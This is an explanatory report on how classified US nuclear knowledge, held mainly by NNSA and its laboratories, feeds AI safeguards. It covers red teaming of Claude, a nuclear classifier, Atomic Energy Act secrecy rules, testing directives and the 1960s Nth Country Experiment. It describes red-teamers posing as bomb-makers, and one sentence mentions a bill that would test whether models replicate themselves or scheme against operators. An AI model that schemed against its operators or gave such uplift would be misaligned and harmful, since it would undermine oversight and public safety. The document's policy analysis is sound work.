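# Classified government knowledge of nuclear and radiological threats and its role in AI safeguards

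## Who holds nuclear secrets and why AI developers need them

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models could help people cause mass harm, including with nuclear weapons. Judging a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires knowledge that is partly secret. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) holds most of that knowledge. NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against nuclear terrorism and proliferation. In 2024, it began testing models made by the AI company Anthropic for nuclear and radiological risk, and the two later built a safeguard together.

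Suppose a tester at an AI company poses as someone who wants to build a bomb and asks the model about weapons design, and the model's answer includes a specific number. A tester with a physics degree can see that nothing in the answer is physically absurd, but can't tell whether the number is right. If it's wrong, it won't help a bomb-maker. If it's right, it may already be in a public, declassified report, or it may still be secret. A secret number would be a serious problem, and no one at the company would be able to recognize it. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for going to the government, saying that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone.

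A statement's secrecy also doesn't determine how much it would help an attacker. A secret detail about how a modern warhead ages may be useless to a terrorist group, while a well-organised summary of public material might save the same group months. So the tester needs a person who knows the secrets and can judge whether the reply matters, more than a list of secrets. That person probably works for the government or one of its contractors, and may not be free to explain the judgement.

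Frontier AI means general-purpose models at the current state of the art, a set that changes as the field advances. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, take this definition from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers. A frontier developer is a company that builds such models. The tester in the example was red teaming, which Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) defines as experts testing a system by trying to break it. For nuclear risk, this means acting as a misuser would to find out what harmful help the model gives. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model over what they could do with other sources, so a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

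A classifier is an automated system that labels conversations, here as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to the labeller behind an email spam filter. Its developers face a version of the tester's problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as concerning before software can look for it. Reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that companies have found it tricky to tell legitimate research inquiries from harmful ones. Finally, a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards, and it is often the main account outsiders have of what the company checked.

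### Bombs, dirty bombs and sabotaged plants

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a chain reaction in plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A dirty bomb uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material, without a nuclear reaction. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb, and its radioactive cloud could spread over thousands of square miles, while a dirty bomb's radiation could spread over a few blocks or miles. In most dirty bombs the explosive itself would hurt people more than the radiation, and the attacker's main aims would be to contaminate the area and frighten people.

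Radiological threats also involve different materials from nuclear ones. Hospitals, research facilities and building sites routinely use radioactive sources, under more than 22,000 licences that the NRC and its partner states administer. The vast majority of these materials would be no use in a dirty bomb. Warhead design secrets have little bearing on radiological threats. A developer worried about such threats would want to know which sources are dangerous and how well their owners guard them.

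Terrorism specialists divide nuclear threats further. Gregoric of the International Atomic Energy Agency, in *IAEA Activities in Preventing Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism*, distinguished terrorists who acquire a finished weapon from those who acquire nuclear material and improvise a device. Sabotage of a nuclear power plant is harder to classify because it releases radiation without a nuclear explosion. It still counts as a nuclear threat, and nuclear security specialists handle it together with the theft of weapons-usable material because the same fences, guards and computer defences protect against both.

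Designing a weapon may not be the hardest part for a group without a state behind it. Case Lackner and Kara judge that a modern weapon is probably beyond such a group, but they accept that it might manage a crude device using information already in public. In that case, the main bottleneck is getting the nuclear material. This argument covers only non-state groups. A government that already has the material, or can make it, faces other obstacles, and design knowledge is presumably more useful to it.

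The bottleneck argument offers a possible way around the secrecy problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, an update from January 2026, proposes that developers avoid classified weapons questions by working upstream, on the security of materials and facilities. The proposal is only partly convincing because, as the update acknowledges, much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and threat scenarios is also sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the facility. Without it, developers find it hard to map the routes to harm, design tests or decide what level of ability should worry them. Developers working upstream would therefore still need secret information, and it is held by many governments and plant operators instead of a single weapons agency.

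How much a model could help also depends on the threat. Case Lackner and Kara report that experts at workshops held in 2025 by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Forum thought a model would help most with choosing a facility and planning an attack. Regulatory filings, environmental reviews and court papers contain more information about nuclear plants than most people could digest unaided. Some of the experts replied that software could sift large amounts of data long before the latest models, so it is uncertain how much uplift these models add.

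### The agency and its laboratories

Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024) lists its four missions: maintaining the stockpile, preventing proliferation, countering nuclear and radiological terrorism, and supplying reactors to the Navy. Around 2,000 federal employees oversee eight sites with a total workforce of more than 57,000.

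Three of those sites are the national laboratories at the centre of weapons science. Los Alamos, founded in 1943, and Lawrence Livermore, founded in 1952, designed the nuclear part of every US weapon. Sandia was responsible for the parts that arm, fuze and fire a weapon, and for fitting it to the missile or aircraft that carries it. Roughly 33,000 people worked on nuclear weapons at the three laboratories in 2022. Contractors run all three, so most of the people who know the government's secrets are not government employees. The consortium that runs Los Alamos, for example, includes the University of California and Texas A&M.

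A smaller part of NNSA studies what an amateur with stolen material would try, which warhead designers do not necessarily learn from their own work. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes a Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response programme that evaluates nuclear and radiological threats and prepares for emergencies. The programme includes the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which helps protect events such as the 2026 football World Cup. NNSA requested about $686 million for the programme for the 2027 fiscal year, up from $531 million. That is about 2 per cent of the agency's whole request.

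AI testing seems to have grown out of this side of the agency. When Axios reported on the work with Anthropic in 2024, the NNSA official who commented was Wendin Smith, whose title covered counterterrorism and counterproliferation. The Department of Energy's *AI* page describes NNSA as the US government's lead for testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

### Levels and clearances

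Access to a nuclear secret depends on how the information is labeled and on the status of the person seeking it. The central label is Restricted Data. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or moved to another category. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this information is secret from the moment it exists.

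Officials classify Restricted Data at one of three levels, based on the damage they would expect from a leak. Top Secret is for information whose leak would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret is for information whose leak would cause serious damage. Confidential, the lowest level, is for information whose leak would pose "undue risk to the common defense and security". Controlled but unclassified information ranks below all three. It is not legally secret, but holders may share it only with approved recipients.

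To see classified nuclear information, people need an authorisation that matches it. The Department of Energy's *Departmental Personnel Security FAQs* describe two kinds, L and Q. An L corresponds roughly to a Confidential or Secret clearance at other agencies, and a Q to a Top Secret one. The department considers Restricted Data more sensitive than other classified information, so a person needs a Q even for Restricted Data at the Secret level. A Q makes a person eligible to see classified material only when their official duties require it.

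Hiring a former weapons scientist therefore only partly helps an AI company. The new employee can't consult classified files without a government task that calls for them, and can't share their contents with uncleared colleagues. Broadly, the company can give cleared people access to its model on a computer system approved for classified information, or the government can use its classified knowledge to write new material that the company is allowed to read. NNSA and Anthropic did both. Agency staff tested Claude in a top-secret environment, and NNSA later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for its classifier.

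### Five parts of expertise

Work on AI safeguards against nuclear and radiological threats takes at least five kinds of expertise, and no single institution is strong in all of them. Public statements about this work tend to treat expertise as one thing, which the government has and industry lacks. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, told Axios in 2024 that judging some of the security risks of AI takes "unique expertise" held by the federal government, which is plausible for part of the work.

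People usually have threat knowledge in mind, which means knowing what an attacker would need, which steps are hard and which information would help. NNSA and the laboratories know the most about this for weapons, and operators and regulators know the plants they run or oversee. How much of this knowledge a developer needs is open to dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is moot if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is strongest against the fear that a model will leak classified facts. It is weaker against the worry that a model will gather and explain public facts, and somebody still has to judge how much those facts would help an attacker.

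The developer controls access to the model. A chat window gives the most limited access, but a developer can also supply unreleased versions, versions without safety training, and records of how people use the product. An outside tester who sees only the public version may measure how well the model refuses and learn little about what it knows. Developers also have confidential information to protect. Anthropic had to keep its users' data from NNSA, which in turn had to keep classified information from Anthropic.

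Testing a model also takes skill in drawing out what it can do, because its answers vary with the wording of a question, the tools it has and the number of attempts. A weapons scientist who asks once and is refused could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Developers and specialist evaluators practise this daily and are probably better at it than most nuclear experts, though a nuclear expert will think of follow-up questions that developers and evaluators would not.

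AI companies have the expertise to engineer safeguards, which involves training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. NNSA supplied the warning signs, and Anthropic's staff turned them into working software.

A person can have the authority to decide whether to release a model without knowing any physics. This authority belongs in the list because the other four change nothing unless someone can act on a bad result. Developers have written their own rules for these decisions in what the Frontier Model Forum calls frontier AI frameworks, documents that set out how a company will identify, manage and reduce large-scale risks from its models. The law determines whether any official could overrule a company's decision.

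### What evidence there is

Some of the evidence about who held these abilities comes from laws and directives that assign the right to know and the duty to test. Researchers have also run experiments on how far an attacker could get with public information alone. Anthropic published figures from a validation test of the classifier on synthetic prompts (questions made up for the test). System cards report the developers' own nuclear evaluations, nuclear experts and critics have given their opinions, and records show which companies and agencies followed the example.

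The most direct evidence would be the results of NNSA's own tests: what its staff asked Claude, how it answered, and how helpful they thought the answers would be to someone. Axios reported in 2024 that Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because the testing was sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders cannot tell from this lack of disclosure whether the model knew nothing dangerous or alarmed its testers.

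## What laws and government directives say about who may know and test

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 determines who in the United States may know how nuclear weapons work, and a president cannot change it by executive order. The rules on who should test AI models for nuclear risk are newer and much weaker. They come almost entirely from presidential directives, and President Trump revoked the earliest of them on his first day back in office.

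### Born secret

The Act's definition of Restricted Data begins with "all data concerning", and section 142 sets out how data can be removed from the category. The CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) has the same wording as today's definition, so the definition has been stable for more than forty years.

The definition does not specify who must have produced the data. For most American secrets, an official must decide that a leak would harm the country, and the government must own or control the information. Restricted Data needs no such decision. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine, though neither phrase is in the Act. The encyclopaedia article *Restricted Data* explains that the doctrine is an interpretation of "all data" and extends to information that no government agency created. In 2001, the Department of Energy applied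 it to private work by classifying information about a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed.

Declassification is slow by design. The US Code, as published on govinfo, requires a continuous review of what officials could release without undue risk. The Department of Defense must agree to release data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and the president settles any dispute. NNSA therefore can't declassify a fact about warheads just because an AI company needs it for a test.

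Access to Restricted Data requires a background investigation and a finding that giving the person access would not endanger national security. A company that wants to hold the data on its own premises also needs a facility clearance, and officials check who owns and controls the business, which could be a problem for an AI company with large foreign investors. One provision in govinfo's *International cooperation* lets the president authorise sharing with foreign governments on subjects such as civilian reactors and health and safety, but never on the design or fabrication of weapons. Another part of the same section allows closer exchanges with a few allies, and the United States has shared weapons design information with Britain since 1958.

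The penalties for disclosure depend on intent. Under section 224 of the Act, someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life. Someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Section 227 covers current and former government employees and contractors who knowingly pass the data to an unauthorised person, even if they intend no harm, and anyone who conspires to receive it. The maximum fine under that section is $12,500. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as it did in 1979.

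### The Progressive case

The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had compiled it from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy around the bomb stifled public debate more than it protected anyone. When the editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help remove that data. The editors refused, and the government sued.

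In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes an industrial base that few countries have. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, and he considered wrongly allowing publication far worse than delaying a magazine. He also held that the Act's ban on "communicating" Restricted Data covered publication in the press, which the magazine's lawyers disputed.

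Government lawyers also argued that even facts from public sources could be classified once someone had collected and combined them, if the combination was dangerous enough. That argument now matters for AI. Morland's defenders replied that the facts were already public. One of their researchers found a report with much of the same information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and the government answered that someone had declassified it by mistake.

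The case ended before the appeals court ruled on any of this. In September 1979, days after the court heard arguments, another Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped its case the next day. The Progressive published the article in its November issue, and prosecutors charged no one.

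Warren's decision is therefore a preliminary ruling by one trial judge in a case the government abandoned. It gives some support to the born secret doctrine but leaves open whether the doctrine could survive a full First Amendment challenge. The case also exposed a practical weakness in the doctrine, because nobody outside the government knew for certain that Morland had the physics right until the government sued to stop him.

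### What a company without clearances may do

The Act does not stop a company from asking its own model how nuclear weapons work. Section 225 makes it a crime to acquire Restricted Data, but only with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and a safety tester has neither aim. But if the model's answer is correct and secret, the company now has Restricted Data in a test log on an ordinary server. Officials might then want the log destroyed. In a loosely similar case in 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy's predecessor in this field, had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe.

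Checking the answer is harder than getting it. The company can search the declassified literature and the Department of Energy's published list of declassification decisions going back to 1946. If it finds no match, it can't rely on asking someone with a clearance, because Department regulations forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of classified information that appears in public or commenting on whether it is classified. A former weapons designer on the company's staff would break this rule by telling a colleague that a number is right, and may break it by saying the number is wrong.

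The Department of Energy's *RD FRD Subject Area Indicators* (2021) is a public guide to topics that may signal Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and is still secret despite its name. The guide refers to two laws from the late 1990s that required officials to check old government records for nuclear secrets before releasing them. A company could use such a list to decide which transcripts need careful handling, but the list would not help it judge whether a particular figure is correct or how much the figure would help someone.

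Written test materials create a further difficulty. To grade a model's answers consistently, testers normally prepare reference answers or a scoring guide. A good scoring guide for weapons design would contain facts that the Act covers. If the company's physicists worked those facts out from open literature, the born secret doctrine might still apply to the result. If they remembered them from earlier government jobs, section 227 would clearly apply. NNSA avoided part of this problem by writing its list of warning signs in a form it could share with Anthropic, so the company could lawfully keep the list on its own systems and build it into software.

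Publishing nuclear test results is the riskiest step, and the law gives companies an incentive to skip government review. A careful company would send its results to the Department of Energy first, but The Progressive did that with its article and ended up in court, while Hansen's letter came out without a review. An AI company depends more on the government's goodwill than a small magazine does, so it will probably publish less than the law allows. This may be part of why system cards have so little detail about nuclear testing, although ordinary caution about helping misusers would also explain it.

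### Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

No court appears to have ruled on whether text written by a language model can be Restricted Data. The Act's wording suggests that it can, because the phrase "all data" has no exception for data without a human author. If the doctrine covers an Australian company's enrichment research, it presumably also covers a correct weapons calculation by an AI model in California. The Act does not cover a model's output when the model only repeats a declassified report.

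The case that matters most in practice lies between those two. A model gathers facts from many public sources and explains how they fit together. The government's argument against The Progressive would make some of that output secret. Few people would want to defend this position in general, because a user could then create a state secret by asking for a literature review. Still, it fits the worry about uplift from well-organised public facts better than the fear of a leak does.

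Criminal liability under the Act, however, depends on what a person intended or had reason to believe. A company that does not know its model can produce weapons secrets has a reasonable defence. That defence weakens once government testers tell the company that it can, and if the company keeps offering the model, it might have trouble arguing that it lacked "reason to believe". Testing could therefore increase a company's legal exposure, although refusing to test would be a poor way for a frontier developer to protect itself.

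The Biden administration treated it as possible that an AI model might disclose secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act. In his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden asked the Energy Department to report each year on its nuclear evaluations of AI models and to recommend any corrective action, including action needed to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Act. This passage does not establish a legal rule about model output.

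### Who received the task of testing

Biden had given the Energy Department its first general task of this kind a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The department had 270 days to develop ways to evaluate whether AI models could generate output that posed nuclear, proliferation, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security. It also had to develop guardrails to reduce those risks. A separate part of the order required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their red teaming.

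The October 2024 memorandum was much more specific about nuclear risk. Biden gave the Secretary of Energy, acting mainly through NNSA, 120 days to seek to develop the capability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk. The testing facilities had to be able to run classified tests, including tests with Restricted Data. NNSA was to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of getting access to it at the right classification level, and where appropriate to test versions trained further to improve their performance. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, received a similar task for cyberattacks. This division made sense because each agency was to test for the threat it already worked on. The AI Safety Institute, a small testing body in the Commerce Department, was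 to be the main point of contact for companies.

In November 2024 that institute set up an inter-agency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce. Its members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the national laboratories. They were to share methods and run joint tests on nuclear, biological, chemical, cyber and other military risks. A single frontier model can raise questions in all of these fields, and no agency covers more than a few of them, which helps explain the number of members.

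NNSA had already been testing Claude since April 2024. In November 2024, Axios reported that it was unclear whether such partnerships would continue under the next president. On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order that revoked Executive Order 14110 and directed his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda. The 120-day deadline that the memorandum had set for NNSA fell a month later.

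Companies' duty to report their training runs and red-team results ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, but more of the agencies' tasks survived. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept government testing of frontier models for nuclear, radiological and other risks, in partnership with developers. It gave the lead to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), working with agencies that had relevant expertise. On its website, the Department of Energy calls NNSA the government's lead for nuclear and radiological testing and says the department also coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats. These statements are compatible if the Center deals with the companies and NNSA judges models' answers to nuclear questions, but neither document specifies who would prevail if they disagreed.

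There is little public evidence that NNSA's task continued. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page that the department last modified in May 2026, still lists adversarial testing of models for nuclear and radiological threats. According to the page, this work follows a strategy set out in executive orders and "National Security Memoranda". Biden used that name for such documents, but Trump's are called "National Security Presidential Memoranda", so the sentence may well be left over from the previous administration. Other parts are clearly newer, since the page opens with the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in science. An editor who kept the testing passage probably thought it was still true, but it is weaker evidence than a budget line or a published test would be.

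The directives changed more than the threat knowledge or the law behind it. NNSA's responsibility for countering nuclear terrorism does not depend on any AI policy, and the Atomic Energy Act still keeps the data from most other people. A president who wanted another body to use nuclear secrets to evaluate AI models would need one with cleared staff who understand weapons, and most of those people work for NNSA or its laboratories.

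### The National Security Agency's classified benchmarks

Trump went further for cyber risk than either president had gone for nuclear risk. On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models exceed that threshold, after consulting other officials.

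The steps that follow are voluntary for the developer. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or any other permission to release a model.

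The Energy Department is not among the agencies named in that section, and the benchmarks concern only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at explaining weapons design would not be covered. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026), Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, argued that the order could serve as a blueprint for other national security risks. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that does name the Secretary of Energy. It directs the secretary and several defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This work may include joint testing, but its aim is to protect the technology from attackers, which has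 little to do with whether a chatbot would help someone build a bomb.

The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that, under the order, major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could turn out too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find the problems. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear what resources the agencies would have for building the benchmarks. The voluntary framework was due by August 1. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it, and *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was still secret in October. Outsiders therefore couldn't see the benchmarks or the terms on which companies were submitting to them.

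In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the necessary technical knowledge could catch a mistake. Liu proposed bringing in research centres that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledged that another reviewer would take time and money, but thought this manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

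The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. A secret test with a single grader can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices, but the proposed assessors depend on the defence establishment for funding, so they would be much less independent of the agencies they were checking than of AI companies. It is also debatable how much an error would matter. As long as participation is voluntary, a company that disagrees with the NSA can formally withdraw, but the government has other means of pressure. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, which must affect how voluntary the framework feels to other developers.

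Liu wrote about cyber risk, but the objection applies at least as well to testing models for nuclear risk, because NNSA knows the secrets, decides what would count as dangerous help, and judges the model's answers. A second opinion would be harder to find than in cybersecurity, where thousands of people outside government can test whether an attack works. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the same legal status as the centres Liu recommends. One laboratory could review another's judgement of a model, as the weapons laboratories have long done with each other's designs, but all three answer to NNSA.

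### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Several proposals in Congress would make voluntary testing a legal requirement, and some would give the Energy Department a much larger role. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the department evaluate advanced models and require developers to take part. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, based on the test results. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have to analyze whether models could replicate themselves or scheme against their operators, as well as their potential for making weapons. Industry and civil liberties groups were both likely to question why an energy agency should approve AI products, according to the article. That question is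 reasonable, because the department's advantage in judging nuclear answers does not obviously extend to judging whether a model is scheming. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported.

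Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the national laboratories, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the leading AI companies would then check the safeguards, with full access to facilities and models. The document reads like the work of a politician's office but names no author or organisation, so its political weight is unclear.

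This would separate the people who write the standard from the people who apply it, a separation Liu found missing at the NSA. The proposed scale is also modelled partly on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, but that comparison is weaker. The department assigns those categories largely by how much radioactive material a building holds, which inspectors can measure. The danger of a model's nuclear knowledge depends on who is asking, what they already have and how well they question the model, and two experts could reasonably disagree about the same transcript. Publishing the levels would also be difficult for nuclear weapons in particular, because a precise description of what a dangerous answer contains could itself be Restricted Data.

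Directives and bills are good evidence of whom politicians trusted with a task, but poor evidence of who is able to do it. On nuclear risk, they have mostly named the same department and its laboratories. Biden's memorandum gave NNSA 120 days to "seek to develop" a way of testing models systematically, which suggests the agency did not yet have one, although its staff had already been questioning Claude for six months. Knowing how a weapon works had been part of their job for decades, but getting that kind of information out of a language model was new to them.

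## Experiments on how far public information takes an attacker

Two government experiments, about sixty years apart, help to test how far public information takes an attacker. In the 1960s, the laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from open sources. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covertly tried to get four popular chatbots to plan terrorist attacks. If an attacker could design a bomb from public sources, the secrets that the Atomic Energy Act protects would be of little use to them, and AI companies might need fewer of those secrets because they could check their models against the same sources.

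### Three physicists at Livermore

France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons when it tested its first bomb in 1960. American analysts, who had been worrying about a fourth country, began to worry about an "Nth". President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In spring 1964, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has compiled the fullest public account of it.

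The laboratory wanted to find out whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. The rules required a "militarily significant" yield but did not specify a number. Participants were to imagine a small country whose foreign relations would change noticeably if it had a few of these weapons.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army officer, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received physics doctorates in 1964, in fields far from weapons. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn the behaviour of iron under high pressure, and Selden liquid helium. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes their own accounts of what they knew beforehand. Dobson had never taken a regular course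 in nuclear physics, but had once seen a chain reaction demonstrated with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had tried to show his interviewer all the nuclear physics he knew, and found it very strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

They were still unusually good physicists. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who coordinated the experiment's technical correspondence, put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When asked, he suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same.

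The participants could use any unclassified source, as long as they recorded where each piece of information came from. Laboratory staff stood in for the imaginary country's technical services and supplied calculations and experimental results on request, using only methods in the open literature. All exchanges were in writing, so that no one could give anything away through a facial expression. The staff also volunteered nothing, and *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without telling the tourist that he is driving the wrong way.

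Under the born secret doctrine, whatever the three worked out would be Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down. They therefore needed Q clearances to read their own notebooks, even though the rules required them to avoid other people's classified information. When Dobson and Selden later briefed audiences in Washington on their work, someone remarked that the briefing's classification ought to be "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

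The isolation was probably not complete. Before the laboratory gave its verdict, Dobson and Selden listed every building they had entered and every possible leak they could remember. A colleague's paperweight had set them speculating. They also saw a secretary rushing to collect seminar notices that had gone out before being declassified, and inferred that the subject mattered to the laboratory. Dobson noted that they would have thought nothing of such things from someone who knew nothing about weapons. An expert's interest in a public fact is therefore itself information. NNSA had the same difficulty decades later when it wrote a list of warning signs for a company to use, because such a list reveals what the agency worries about.

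### The laboratory's verdict

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took almost three. Dobson and Selden had a first complete design at the end of 1965 and submitted the final one in December 1966. They put in about three person-years in total, almost half of it on the final report and other documentation.

Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with the laboratory's computer codes, which the designers had not been allowed to use. Nobody built the device, but the laboratory's test specialists then told the designers to assume it had been fired and gave them the results of the hypothetical test. The supervising committee gave a small party, with a cake that said "Welcome to the Club", on April 10, 1967, the day the experiment formally ended.

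The only facts about the experiment that officials treated as unclassified were that it had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded. A State Department notice announcing one of the briefings added that three physicists working part-time had arrived at a workable weapon design in about three years. Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank saying that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. In their critique, Eby and Germain disagreed with some of the designers' numbers, based on their own calculations, and thought the designers' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Both judgements can be right, because a bomb can miss its predicted yield by a wide margin and still destroy a city.

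Dobson and Selden considered their fission design credible without a test. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, although they said further study might change their minds. Their result therefore provides little evidence about modern warheads, which are the subject of most nuclear secrets.

Energy Department reviewers have withheld most of the rest, including nearly all of the design, the technical appendices and the conclusions about how practical the design was. They cut the 1969 report so heavily that the National Security Archive has appealed, arguing that some of the missing text may already be public in the 1967 report. The reviewers also removed the bibliography. Every item in it was an unclassified publication, so they must be protecting the selection. The government made the same argument against The Progressive's article in 1979. Training data for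 large language models presumably includes some of those publications, but an AI company has no lawful way to look up which ones the physicists found useful.

### What the experiment assumed away

Frank wrote that a country seeking a small stockpile faces two major technical problems, producing the nuclear material and designing the weapon. Livermore studied only the second. Under one rule, the participants assumed that anyone could make any material into any shape, which removed procurement and manufacture from the experiment. The organisers also ignored the political obstacles that treaties create.

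An appendix on costs indicates how much this left out. A typical estimate for a plutonium production facility was $60 million in 1960s money, and running it would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Producing the plutonium was the largest expense of the whole programme, while the design took three physicists a total of about three person-years. The National Security Archive still calls access to such material the most significant barrier to proliferation, and most nuclear experts agree.

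The physicists never had to make parts or deal with ones that didn't fit. They also didn't have to avoid detection, whereas a real programme has to buy equipment without alerting suppliers and keep its staff quiet for years while foreign intelligence services look for it. Dobson and Selden had salaries, a good technical library and, through the committee, the use of a weapons laboratory's computers. A terrorist group is unlikely to have all of these.

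In other ways, the experiment was harder than a real project would have been. The participants lost a lot of time wording requests and interpreting the replies, and they could not test ideas on knowledgeable colleagues, which Frank considered vital to design work. They also chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it interested them more, and believed they could have submitted the other much sooner. Eby and Germain pointed out that a government might care more about quick results than scientific appeal. Three years is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum design time, and a worse estimate of how long a country would need to get a bomb.

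To explain what the missing parts meant, Frank recalled that many people after the Second World War believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, while most technical people thought that passing on understanding was much harder. The National Security Archive connects this to tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice and from working alongside others who have it. The experiment is evidence that capable newcomers can produce a paper design without tacit knowledge of weapons work, but it did not test whether they could have built the bomb. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons development, later said that a terrorist group could certainly manage a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

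### The audit office's test of four chatbots

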